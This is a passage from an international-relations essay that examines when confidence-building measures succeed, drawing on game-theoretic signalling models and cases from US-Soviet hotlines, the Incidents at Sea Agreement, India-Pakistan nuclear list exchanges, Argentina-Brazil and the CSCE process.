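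Kydd answers that a middle range always exists. Yoder and Haynes set out his model with simple payoffs. Two states meet twice, and each time they choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. A peaceful state gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if only it defects, 0 if both defect and −1 if only its partner defects. A hostile state has the same payoffs, except that it gets 2 if only it defects and 1 if both cooperate. In the first meeting, every payoff is multiplied by s, the size of the first stakes relative to the second.

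The range follows from these payoffs. A hostile state that poses as peaceful in the first meeting gives up s whatever its partner does, since it gets 1 instead of 2 from a partner that cooperates, or −1 instead of 0 from one that defects. In return, it can exploit a peaceful partner in the second meeting, which is worth 2p on average if p is the chance that the partner is peaceful. It will not pose if s is greater than 2p. A peaceful state that cooperates in the first meeting gains s if its partner is peaceful and loses s if it is hostile. It also secures cooperation in the second meeting, again worth 2p on average, which it would lose by defecting. When p is below one half, it will cooperate if s is less than 2p / (1 − 2p). Between these two limits, only peaceful states cooperate in the first meeting, so each side learns whether the other is peaceful.

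With p at 0.3, the first stakes can be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.5 times the second, but with p at 0.1 they must be between 0.20 and 0.25 times the second. Some range always remains, which is why Kydd can claim that two peaceful states can always find a way to reassure each other, however mistrustful they are at first. But deeply distrustful governments would have to judge the stakes to within a few hundredths, and no defence ministry can measure the importance of an inspection that precisely.

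Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all of them undergraduates. They paired the participants at random, gave each one either peaceful or hostile payoffs, and told them the chance that their partner was peaceful, which was one in three, one in two, or two in three. The first-round stakes ranged from one-fifth to twice the second-round stakes. Between rounds, each participant guessed the partner's type and earned 50 cents for a correct answer.

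The mechanism worked, but weakly. Peaceful pairs cooperated most often in the second round when the first stakes were intermediate. Peaceful players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest, and participants gave more weight to a cooperative move when it was riskier. But when initial trust was low, peaceful pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Kydd had argued that the starting level of trust should not matter, but in the laboratory it mattered a good deal. Governments have more advice and much more to lose than students playing for a dollar a round. Still, the design favoured the theory, and the result gives the generals some support.

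### A ladder of measures

The officials would meet this difficulty by starting with measures of low exposure and working upwards. Suppose that 80 per cent of the peaceful rivals that accepted the hotline, and 40 per cent of the hostile ones, would also admit observers to their exercises. Of those, suppose that 70 per cent of the peaceful rivals and 10 per cent of the hostile ones would then accept short-notice inspections. As a rival takes the three steps, a state's estimate of the chance that it is peaceful rises from 30 per cent to 33, then to 49, and finally to 87. The ban on large exercises in the previous section required 80 per cent, so a state that would have refused the ban at the outset could now sign it.

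This requires measures that involve increasing exposure. If the state relied only on measures that involve little exposure, such as hotlines, it would need about seventeen acceptances, each as informative as the first, to learn as much as it would from one acceptance of inspections. In practice, later acceptances would be less informative, because a hostile rival that has accepted one hotline has no particular reason to refuse another.

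In their handbook, Krepon and colleagues describe a three-stage process. States begin with what the handbook calls conflict avoidance measures, such as hotlines between local commanders and notice of large exercises. These need little political capital, because no sane leader wants an accidental war. States then move to confidence-building proper, which they might mark by admitting foreign observers to exercises. After making a fragile peace, they strengthen it with limits on exercises and short-notice visits to garrisons.

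The simplest way for a ladder of measures to stall is for the next rung to be too high. If the two neighbours went straight from the hotline to the ban on large exercises, a state at 0.33 would face a threshold of 0.80. Krepon and colleagues make this criticism of the wide-ranging agreements between North and South Korea in the early 1990s, when the two sides had no earlier, smaller successes to reassure them and nothing to cushion a failure.

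A separate problem is that a hostile state may keep every minor promise in order to cheat on a major one, as it would in Kydd's model whenever the first stakes are too small. Anyone who suspects this will discount compliance with the minor promises and may see the whole process as a trick. Fear naturally leads states to take smaller steps, which makes this problem worse.

Most often, though, step-by-step confidence-building stalls at an unresolved dispute. In 1993 Krepon and colleagues found both South Asia and the Middle East stuck between conflict avoidance and confidence-building. Pakistan had agreed with India in 1991 to exchange military bands and hold joint mountaineering expeditions and sailing races, but then postponed these as politically damaging, even though they posed no military danger to it. A Pakistani brigadier nonetheless called the value of the conflict avoidance measures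 "beyond question". Arab governments would negotiate CBMs only once Israel agreed to discuss exchanging land for peace. A better estimate of the rival's intent would not have been enough to get the process moving in either case, because the governments were withholding the next step as a bargaining counter or could not defend it at home.

A state can sometimes bypass the ladder by acting within its own borders. If it releases dissidents or closes a weapons site it no longer wants, its rival can do little to exploit the step, so even a state that expects the worst can accept the risk. The rival may still learn something from the step if a hostile government would have been reluctant to take it.

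### Argentina and Brazil, 1980 to 1991

The officials' strongest case outside Europe is the nuclear rivalry between Argentina and Brazil. Around 1980 both countries had military governments and were developing nuclear technology that could have led to a bomb. By the end of 1991 they had agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites. Krepon and colleagues include a chronology of how they reached that agreement, by Dominique McCoy, with an introduction by the nuclear analyst David Albright.

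In May 1980 the military presidents of Argentina and Brazil signed an agreement to exchange technicians and information on the less sensitive parts of their nuclear programmes. In November 1983 Argentina told Brazil's president that it had learned to enrich uranium, two days before it told the world. Enriched uranium can fuel a reactor or, at high purity, a bomb. Four years later Brazil had also learned to enrich uranium, and it gave Argentina the same two days' notice. This resembles the pattern Osgood described, though neither country gave up anything by telling the other first.

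On 30 November 1985 the new civilian presidents, Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil, signed a joint declaration on nuclear policy at Foz do Iguaçu and set up a working group under their foreign ministries. Alfonsín had wanted mutual inspections, and Brazil's president-elect, Tancredo Neves, had agreed to pursue them. But Neves died before taking office, and Sarney was too weak to overcome his military's opposition. The presidents visited each other's plants instead. In July 1987 Sarney brought fifteen nuclear officials to Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, which was outside international safeguards. In April 1988 Alfonsín attended the opening of Brazil's enrichment plant at Iperó, and that November Sarney visited an Argentine nuclear fuel reprocessing plant. A permanent committee was to meet every 120 days, alternating between the two countries, as Adler would have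 advised.

Their successors, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor de Mello, renounced nuclear weapons in November 1990. In July 1991 they signed an agreement that banned the weapons and created a joint inspection agency, ABACC. Its Argentine inspectors check Brazilian plants, and its Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones. That December they also accepted international inspection. Strictly speaking, ABACC is not a CBM because it verifies a ban; the CBMs were the notices, declarations and visits that preceded it.

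People disagree about how much those measures contributed. Albright calls the restoration of democracy in Argentina and Brazil the key development, because the elected governments put economic recovery first and saw the nuclear programmes as a costly distraction. Foreign suppliers also applied pressure. Washington tied better economic relations to full inspection, and in September 1990 Germany, a major supplier to both countries, made full inspection a condition of nuclear exports. Relations between Argentina and Brazil had also begun to improve before either became a democracy. In October 1979 they and Paraguay settled a long quarrel over dams on the Paraná river, and the nuclear agreement of 1980 followed within months. They had not fought each other since 1852 and had no major territorial dispute. In 1985 Argentina would probably have rated Brazil's peacefulness well above 0.3.

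The visits also revealed less than they might seem to have. In 1990 Collor disclosed that Brazil had run a secret bomb project for fifteen years. The Iperó plant, whose opening Alfonsín had attended, was part of it. So was a test shaft in the Amazon, which Collor closed, shovelling in some of the earth himself. The closure was a domestic act of the kind just described, and it resulted from a new president's decision, not from anything Argentine visitors had uncovered.

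Between 1985 and 1990, Brazil's military blocked inspections but tolerated visits. The visits and committee meetings kept the Brazilian and Argentine nuclear establishments in contact until Brazil had a president who was willing to go further and could build on five years of joint work. The two countries might have reached the same agreement without the visits, since democracy and German pressure did not depend on them, but they would probably have found it harder to design a joint agency so quickly. This case suggests that CBMs can turn a general improvement in relations into confidence about a specific danger, but it does not show that they can start the improvement between enemies.

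### Friendly acts that observers explain away

The arithmetic so far assumes that the observer interprets the rival's act fairly. Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people tend to fit new information into what they already believe. Deborah Welch Larson, in *Anatomy of Mistrust* (1997), attributed missed opportunities for American–Soviet cooperation partly to this habit. The standard example is John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state. When the Soviet Union announced in 1956 that it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men, he replied that he would rather have those men standing guard than making atomic bombs.

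In the terms used above, Dulles raised the share of hostile rivals he thought would act the same way. If an observer decides that 60 per cent of hostile states would have accepted the inspections, instead of 10 per cent, the estimate rises only from 0.30 to 0.33, and the costly signal is no stronger evidence than the hotline. The observer's judgement may be reasonable, since the Soviet Union did have economic reasons to want fewer soldiers and nobody knows the true percentages.

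Some experimental evidence supports the objection. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, ran two survey experiments with members of the American public on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The people most likely to revise their beliefs were those who needed reassurance least, so costly signals drove opinions further apart. *Quick on the Draw*, a study of how Americans read costly signals, notes that researchers have mostly tested how people interpret threats and have studied reassurance less, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any one result. But if doves become more trusting while hawks do not, a measure may fail wherever hawks hold a veto, as Brazil's officers did in 1985.

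Larson did not conclude that reassurance is hopeless, and Osgood's advice to keep making concessions is one reply to the objection. An observer can explain away a single concession but has to find a new excuse for each one that follows, especially if the concessions come in different fields and have no common motive except a wish for better relations. Another reply is to choose the signal with the sceptic in mind. Kertzer and colleagues conclude that a successful signaller needs to know something about the recipient's outlook. A general who dismisses speeches and summits may take notice of his own inspectors' reports, which is a reason to pair Kydd's signals with Holst's evidence.

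The best safeguard is for the sceptic to say in advance which acts would show sincere intent. In April 1953 Eisenhower listed several, including Soviet signature of a treaty on Austria, which was still under four-power occupation. The Soviet Union signed two years later and withdrew its troops that autumn. In a 1987 article, Larson treats the treaty as a concession that involved real sacrifice and helped overcome American resistance to a summit. The leaders met at Geneva in July 1955, where Eisenhower unsuccessfully proposed open skies.

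## The case that a shared fear of accidents is enough

The generals and the officials both think a confidence-building measure's success depends on the rival's intent. The generals want more reason to trust that intent before they agree to a measure, while the officials think small measures build that trust. A third group holds that some measures help whatever the rival intends, because even a hostile state can stumble into a war at a time it did not choose.

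*Confidence Building Measures for the Cyber Domain* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018) describes how rivals have used CBMs when they distrusted each other too much for arms control but both saw how they could fight by mistake. During the Cold War, some scholars and policymakers feared that such measures could hide a surprise attack. Borghard and Lonergan argue that governments overcame this fear because they cared more about avoiding an inadvertent war that might turn nuclear.

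### A benefit that does not depend on intent

The generals' bet gave a measure no value at all if the rival turned out to be hostile. To correct that, let B be what the state gains from the measure even then, mainly through fewer accidents and misreadings. As before, p is the chance that the rival is peaceful, G the gain if it is, and L the loss if it is not. The extension is again an invented illustration, not a formula from the literature. The state should sign if

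pG + (1 − p)(B − L) > 0

If B is larger than L, this holds at any p, even zero. If the two are equal, it holds at any p above zero. The state needs some minimum confidence in its rival only if B is smaller than L, in which case p must exceed (L − B) / (L − B + G).

Suppose that an unintended war would do the state 100 units of harm, where G is 1 unit, and that a hotline cuts the chance of such a war from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. B is then 0.5, which exceeds the hotline's L of 0.2, so the state should install the line even with a rival it knows to be hostile. A ban on large exercises might prevent as many accidents, but its L is 4, and a B of 0.5 lowers the confidence it requires only from 80 per cent to about 78. The argument therefore works for measures with a small L that prevent very harmful accidents, but it does little to weaken the generals' case on other measures.

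B depends on how likely the state thinks an accident is. A government that puts the chance of an unintended war at 1 in 1,000, and expects the hotline to halve it, has a B of 0.05 and would want to be about 13 per cent sure that its rival is peaceful before signing. If a bad scare then raises its estimate to 1 in 100, it will sign even if its opinion of the rival has not improved. B also depends on the rival's conduct, because a hotline works only if the rival answers it. Both sides therefore have to fear an accident, and North Korea's silence on the hotlines in 2023 suggests that they do not always do so.

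### Krepon's first stage

Krepon describes much the same test, without the notation, for conflict avoidance, the first of his three stages. A conflict avoidance measure must not worsen any state's security or add to hostility, which roughly means that B must be at least as large as L for every signatory. Beyond that, the parties need only see "separate value" in the step. They can have different motives and unequal armies, and they need not recognise each other. Israel and Syria accepted American monitoring flights over their ceasefire zones after 1974 without having diplomatic relations. Israeli and Jordanian intelligence set up a hotline in 1975, nineteen years before their governments made peace.

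Krepon's second stage, confidence-building proper, demands far more of leaders because they have to take political risks over the dispute itself. In the third, former enemies try to make the peace hard to reverse, for example through trade institutions and nearly unrestricted overflights. Krepon regards conflict avoidance, the first stage, as a precondition for the second, since peacemaking always suffers setbacks and the earlier measures limit the damage. The case that shared danger is enough doesn't depend on that claim. Two governments could install a hotline and never go further. Krepon himself calls buying time "a neutral profession", since a state can use a lull to negotiate, to freeze the conflict or to prepare for the next war.

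### The hotline and the nuclear accidents agreement

Supporters of this position usually begin with the 1963 hotline, which came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The idea was older. According to the official American narrative published with the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), Washington had included fast communications between heads of government in its draft disarmament treaty in April 1962, and Moscow had added a similar clause to its own draft that July. But Moscow would not agree to the clause apart from its plan for general and complete disarmament, so nothing came of it.

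During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev had to negotiate by letters that took hours to encode, send and translate. To save time, Khrushchev had his final message read out on Radio Moscow. On 12 December the Americans proposed several measures against accidental war and suggested that governments could adopt them separately. The two sides signed the hotline memorandum on 20 June 1963. The crisis seems to have made them willing to accept the hotline without the rest of the bargain.

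Washington and Moscow also designed the link to reveal little about either side. It joined a pair of teleprinters by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each government wrote in its own language and supplied the tapes needed to decode its own messages, so presumably neither had to reveal its ordinary ciphers. During the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, Washington used the link to explain its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean, and the two governments used it again during the 1973 war. They agreed to add a facsimile link in 1984, when relations were about as bad as at any time since the Cuban missile crisis.

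An agreement of 30 September 1971 dealt directly with nuclear accidents. It grew out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), where early discussions showed that both the U.S. and Soviet delegations worried about accidental war, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971). Each side agreed to tell the other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and about unidentified objects on its warning systems if these could create a risk of war. Each also agreed to announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. They would use the hotline for urgent messages.

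A hostile state has good reason to keep the first of these promises. If one of its warheads went off by accident, it would badly want its rival to know that. A state planning an attack might call its first explosion an accident to gain a few minutes, so L is not quite zero. A greater weakness is that the text leaves so much to each government's judgement. Each maintains its safeguards "as it deems necessary", and each decides whether a false alarm was dangerous enough to report. On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites wrongly indicated that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer judged it a false alarm, and the episode stayed secret until after the Cold War.

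### Incidents at sea

The best evidence comes from the American and Soviet navies. In the 1960s their ships shadowed and sometimes rammed each other, and their aircraft flew mock attacks. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after several low passes by the carrier USS *Essex*, killing everyone aboard. Washington had proposed talks two months earlier, and Moscow took until November 1970 to accept, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The work then went quickly, which Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, credits to the naval staffs, who settled the terms in two nine-day sessions away from political attention. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

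Under its rules, ships must keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and stay out of the way of the other side's formations, especially when those formations are launching aircraft. They must not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on their bridges. Pilots must not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft, and naval attachés in the two capitals handle complaints. Delegations meet every year to review incidents. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships.

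None of this stops one navy from following another. A surveillance ship may stay with a carrier for weeks as long as it keeps a safe distance. The Soviet side wanted the text to specify that distance, but the American side refused. Richard Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, thinks the agreement was possible only because Moscow gave way. Both navies kept nearly all their freedom of action, which is why L was so low.

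Incidents appear to have become much rarer, though the data are poor. Pedrozo (2012) reports in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* that they fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years, but takes the figures from an article by a retired admiral, Eric McVadon, and gives no year-by-year series. John Lehman, Secretary of the Navy under Reagan, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Some of the fall must have had other causes. Relations were already improving in 1972, and the American withdrawal from Vietnam removed one place where the fleets had crowded each other. The 1973 Arab-Israeli war was a harder test, because nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides. Pedrozo writes that no serious incident occurred between them.

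Relations were no longer improving by 1980, so the agreement's record in that decade is a better test of whether fear of accidents is enough. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Winkler (2022) reports in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that in April 1980 the Americans counted eight Soviet violations against one ship, the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow on 12 May. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and that Moscow might treat a postponement as a breach. The delegation went but declined the usual excursions, and its Soviet hosts kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

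The reviews changed behaviour on both sides. Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at a review, "those practices stopped", and that the US Navy had changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. That September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships harassed the vessels searching for the wreckage. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began With a Lie* (2016), Washington protested through the agreement, and the commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled that the harassment ended. These are the recollections of American officials who were proud of the arrangement, but they had no obvious reason to invent Soviet compliance in 1983, when tensions were high. Eleven more NATO members evidently thought the model worth copying and signed similar agreements with Moscow, according to the European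 Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

### India and Pakistan's lists

Repeated fighting between India and Pakistan has tested a measure of this kind. On 31 December 1988 the two governments signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Every 1 January they exchange lists of the sites it covers, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (2026). The case fits the argument a little awkwardly because the danger is more a deliberate strike than an accident. Pakistan had feared for years that India would bomb its enrichment plant at Kahuta. But a strike on a working reactor could spread radioactive material across the border even if the attacker didn't intend it, and each government gains if its own reactors are spared, however hostile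 the other is.

The generals in the first section feared that a hostile neighbour would use a list of army units to choose its targets. India and Pakistan, however, give each other the coordinates of their nuclear plants in the hope that the other side will avoid them. They can take this risk because each decides what to declare. Listing a reactor that the rival's satellites photographed long ago tells the rival nothing new, whereas listing a secret plant would reveal it.

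That incentive probably explains the doubts about whether the lists are complete. After the first exchange, reports circulated that each government had left out a uranium enrichment plant. Neither publishes its list, and the agreement provides for no inspections, so outsiders cannot check. During the fighting of May 2025, a rumour spread that India had struck a nuclear storage site in Pakistan's Kirana Hills. India's air force denied it, and an Indian air marshal said he had not known of anything nuclear there. The International Atomic Energy Agency found no sign of a radiation leak.

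The exchange survived the fighting. On 1 January 2026 the two governments swapped lists for the 35th year running, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026), while relations remained in what Rediff's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* (2026) called a "deep freeze". By contrast, India suspended their treaty on sharing the Indus rivers in April 2025, after an attack on tourists in Kashmir. Krepon had described that treaty in 1998 as the most significant cooperative agreement between them. India could put pressure on Pakistan by withholding cooperation over water but not by withholding a list of its own reactors, which may be partly why the exchange has lasted. The agreement is also hard to credit with protecting the plants, since both governments already had strong reasons not to bomb a neighbour's reactor.

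### Objections

The generals can reply that the hotline supports their view, since it took a brush with nuclear war to produce it. The two governments' perceptions did shift first. Yu (2022), a scholar at Peking University, says in *US-Soviet Top-Down Trust-Building* that the crisis left both leaderships agreed that they must never fight a nuclear war. But this was a change in how they saw the danger. In the terms used above, B rose, while the generals' argument is about p. The distinction matters in practice because a government may wait decades for its rival to become friendlier, but it can learn about accidents from a war game or somebody else's near miss.

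A better version of the objection is that perceptions of intent were also improving. The governments signed the agreements of 1971 and 1972 during détente, and Yu lists that timing among the conditions that would be hard to reproduce between Washington and Beijing. Even the hotline came during the thaw that Darilek describes. These cases are therefore stronger evidence that measures against accidents can outlast a good relationship than that governments can agree on them during a bad one.

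At least one agreement to prevent accidents clearly began when relations were bad. In October 2015, nineteen months after Russia annexed Crimea, American and Russian commanders agreed on rules to keep their aircraft apart over Syria and set up a communications line on the ground. The Americans also told the Russians where their special forces were, so that Russia would not bomb them. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists this arrangement, the hotline and the agreements of 1971 and 1972 as still in force in January 2020. By then the two governments had suspended their working groups on arms control and on computer security because of Ukraine. The Vienna Document was also still in force, however, so agreements to prevent accidents were not the only ones to survive.

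Critics also complain, correctly, that these measures left the rivalry where it was, which limits what supporters can claim. Of the four meanings of success, agreement is the easiest to show. The record on compliance is good at sea and uncertain for the Indian and Pakistani lists. These measures plausibly helped in the crises of 1967 and 1973, though nobody can know what would have happened without the hotline or the naval rules. They did not change how the rivals saw each other's intent, but the case for them doesn't depend on that. Krepon goes further and credits the hotline and the naval agreement with helping to prevent unintended escalation until Gorbachev was ready to end the contest. If he is right, they mattered a great deal even though they did not reconcile the two sides.

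A channel built to clear up misreadings can also do little about an act that the rival intends. In the autumn of 2016 President Obama used the link between the American and Russian nuclear risk reduction centres to warn President Putin about computer attacks during the American election. Borghard and Lonergan consider the effect uncertain. Russian hackers got into a small number of state election systems, but it is not known whether they did so before or after the warning.

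The most damaging objection is that some states benefit from risk. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a state can pressure a rival by creating a danger that neither fully controls, as when its ship crosses another's bow and leaves the other captain to turn away. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones that were asserting a right of passage through Soviet waters in the Black Sea. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, in force for sixteen years, had not prevented the collisions. The two governments dealt with the problem the following year by settling part of the dispute, when they agreed on how to interpret the law of innocent passage.

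On 12 April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low over the destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. Eight weeks later the U.S. and Russian navies held their review in Moscow as usual, according to U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*. In February 2017 another Russian aircraft passed within 200 yards of the USS *Porter* at more than 500 knots. If the pilots were acting on instructions, the Russian government presumably wanted the Americans to feel that operating near Russia was dangerous.

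A state with that aim loses from safer encounters, so B is negative. If it expects to lose 0.3 in leverage from a measure that otherwise has the hotline's values, the confidence it needs in its rival rises from about 17 per cent to 33. It would have to think better of its rival before accepting even a minor measure, as the generals say.

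## Which came first in Europe, 1967 to 1990

Europe has the longest record of CBMs, and relations there improved, collapsed and improved again while governments negotiated them. The thirty-five states of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) agreed on modest measures during the détente of the 1970s, on a new conference in 1983, when relations were very poor, and on inspections in 1986, after Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in Moscow. This sequence makes it possible to check whether, and how, anyone's view of the rival had changed before each agreement.

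### Détente before Helsinki

In December 1967 NATO's foreign ministers approved the Harmel Report on the alliance's future, named after Pierre Harmel, the Belgian foreign minister who had proposed it. They declared military defence and détente complementary, though many in the West had seen them as alternatives. The allies would stay strong enough to deter an attack while seeking a more stable relationship with the East. Fisher counts this as an important shift in thinking about European security and traces the first European confidence-building measures to it.

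The ministers had changed their policy, but not necessarily their opinion of Soviet intentions. A government can expect a rival to remain dangerous and still decide to talk to it while keeping a strong defence. Eight months later Soviet-led armies invaded Czechoslovakia, and after a pause the allies continued the same policy. The generals think perceptions must shift first. The Harmel Report supports them only if the shift they mean is coming to believe that a deal is possible, which is a much smaller change than thinking better of the rival.

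West Germany's eastern treaties are better evidence for the generals. In 1970 Willy Brandt's government signed treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland that renounced force and accepted the existing borders, including Polish rule over land that had been German until 1945. Soviet and Polish leaders had long said West Germany meant to recover that land. Brandt took a serious political risk at home, where the opposition came within two votes of replacing him in April 1972. A government planning to take the land back would hardly have run that risk, so the treaties were a credible signal of its intentions, and Moscow and Warsaw probably thought West Germany less dangerous afterwards. Moscow also made a concession in September 1971, when it signed an agreement on Berlin with the United States, Britain and France and promised not to impede civilian traffic between West Germany and West Berlin.

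The treaties also removed a diplomatic obstacle. Under its Hallstein Doctrine, West Germany had refused relations with almost any state that recognised East Germany, and a European security conference could hardly meet without East Germany. Kosaka (2026), in *From Confidence-Building Measures to Arms Control and Disarmament in the Helsinki Process*, gives this as a main reason why détente in the 1960s was conducted between pairs of countries, as with the hotlines that Paris and London set up with Moscow in 1966 and 1967. The conference would have had to wait until Brandt dropped the doctrine, whether or not threat perceptions had improved. Détente preceded the first European CBMs, but we can't tell from the order of events how much it contributed by raising trust and how much by getting East Germany a seat.

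### The Helsinki measures

In the Helsinki Final Act, signed on 1 August 1975, the CSCE states committed to announcing manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead and left the other measures voluntary. The Soviet Union had to announce only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European border, so it could exercise across most of European Russia without announcing it. A host could choose whether to invite observers and what to show them. In *Lessons Learned from the Process towards CSBMs and Disarmament in Europe*, Lundin (2019), a Swedish diplomat during the talks of the 1980s, recalls a joke that CBM stood for "calorie building meals" because the observers ate well and learned little.

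According to Darilek, neither superpower really welcomed these measures. The neutral and non-aligned states pushed for them because NATO and the Warsaw Pact had shut them out of the separate talks on cutting troops in Central Europe. Moscow wanted the Final Act mainly for its recognition of the postwar borders, and it could tolerate a few notifications to get it. None of the three positions on timing accounts for this motive. In the generals' bet, a government that gains something else from the agreement has a larger G, so it may sign even if its opinion of the rival and its fear of accidents have not changed.

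Helsinki is therefore weak evidence for either position. The measures followed a thaw, as the generals would expect, but exposed the signatories to so little risk that they hardly needed one. Kosaka stresses shared danger, observing that the signatories agreed on avoiding war even though they could not reconcile some of the Final Act's principles, such as respect for human rights and non-intervention in internal affairs. The following years were a better test of the officials' claim that measures help create the shift. If notifications improve a rival's opinion or conduct, some effect should have been visible by 1980.

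### Afghanistan and Poland

Détente ended after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. The following summer Polish strikers founded Solidarity, an independent trade union that soon had millions of members, and Moscow began to use military exercises to frighten them. In March and April 1981 the Warsaw Pact prolonged Soyuz-81, an exercise in and around Poland, while the Polish government was bargaining with the union. In early September, as Solidarity opened its first national congress in Gdańsk, Soviet forces held a much larger exercise, Zapad-81, in Belorussia, the Baltic republics and the Baltic Sea. The Soviet news agency put the number of troops at about 100,000.

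Moscow gave 21 days' notice of Zapad-81, as the Final Act required, but its notification left out the exercise's name and the number of troops, which the Act also asked for. The Reagan administration later told Congress that Moscow had violated its political commitment.

The omission mattered less than how Moscow used the exercise. Supporters of the Helsinki measures had hoped that compulsory notice would make it harder for Moscow to menace its allies with a sudden show of force. But a state that wants to frighten a neighbour has no reason to hide an exercise, and a notification that listed all 100,000 troops might have frightened the Poles more. Six years of notifications had evidently not made Moscow more reluctant to threaten Poland. This is evidence against the officials' view, although they could fairly say that such weak measures were never likely to change much.

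Western governments still wanted CBMs, but concluded that they needed stronger, binding ones that they could verify. Darilek describes the next generation of measures as partly a reaction to the collapse of détente. As Western governments came to trust Moscow less, they wanted to see more of the Soviet army, which was no more willing than before to be observed.

### An agreement to talk, September 1983

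In January 1978, before the relapse, France had proposed a new conference. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted a first stage on CBMs and a second on cuts in conventional forces, both covering Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals. In *Overcoming the Second Cold War*, Kosaka uses British, French and American archives to reconstruct what followed. The nine members of the European Communities backed the first stage in November 1979, and NATO backed it a few weeks later. The CSCE states then spent three years arguing over the conference's mandate at a review meeting in Madrid.

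Both sides' motives had little to do with trust. West European governments wanted to keep some détente alive. They also wanted to show the hundreds of thousands of people marching against NATO's planned deployment of new American missiles in Europe that they were working on arms control. Moscow hoped to use the conference to obstruct the missiles. In February 1981, fourteen months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev offered to extend CBMs to the whole European part of the Soviet Union if the West made a matching extension. The offer was a real concession in principle, and it came from a leader who was not a reformer.

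On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. A week later the American secretary of state, George Shultz, met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in Madrid. It was the tensest meeting an experienced interpreter had seen in twenty years. Within days the thirty-five states still adopted the mandate, which called for confidence-building measures that were militarily significant, politically binding and verifiable, and that covered the whole of Europe.

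The timing is a little less remarkable than it sounds, because all thirty-five states except Malta had accepted the text in July. But no government used the airliner as a reason to stop the conference, although the CSCE worked by consensus and any of them could have done so.

In November 1983 the West German parliament accepted the missiles, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces. By the end of the year the talks on strategic weapons and on troops in Central Europe had stopped too. When the new conference opened in Stockholm on 17 January 1984, it was the only East–West arms negotiation still going. The French had lobbied for foreign ministers to attend, and both Shultz and Gromyko came. Gromyko attacked the West in his speech but privately agreed with Shultz to restart the talks on troops in Central Europe, which resumed in March.

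Two blocs that expected the worst of each other still sat down to talk, which refutes the strongest form of the generals' claim as far as negotiation is concerned. The third group can point to what those involved thought at the time. In memoirs quoted by Kosaka, Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote of Shultz and Gromyko in Stockholm that "both were trying to find their way out of the dangerous impasse". In Lundin's account, even Gromyko, a hardliner, worried that the two sides could not risk wrecking a process even as minor as the Stockholm conference seemed.

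Some Western leaders had changed their view of Moscow, though they did not think it any friendlier. In *The Crisis that Didn't Erupt*, Oleg Grinevsky, who led the Soviet delegation in Stockholm, blames the tension of those years on two leaderships that did not want war but did not understand each other and so suspected the worst. In the autumn of 1983 several people in the West began to see the problem in a similar way. French officials noticed a growing Soviet fear of encirclement, and Margaret Thatcher accepted advice that Britain should deepen contacts with the East because it would have to live with the Soviet Union for a long time. In November Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that somebody should tell them nobody intended to attack.

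The generals could call this a shift in perceived intent, since a frightened rival is less likely than a greedy one to attack without provocation. But seeing Moscow as frightened gave Reagan no reason to expect it to keep an agreement. It did give him reason to think that reassurance might make him safer. A frightened enemy might also start a war by mistake, so the shift seems closer to a recognition of shared danger.

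### Fourteen months without Gorbachev

The conference had been meeting for fourteen months when Gorbachev took office on 11 March 1985. The two blocs began with incompatible proposals. NATO wanted exchanges of military information, forecasts and notices of exercises, compulsory observers, inspections and better communications. The Warsaw Pact mainly wanted declarations, including a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, a treaty on the non-use of force, and nuclear-free zones. Governments can't verify a promise by inspection, and most of the Eastern proposals were aimed at NATO's new missiles.

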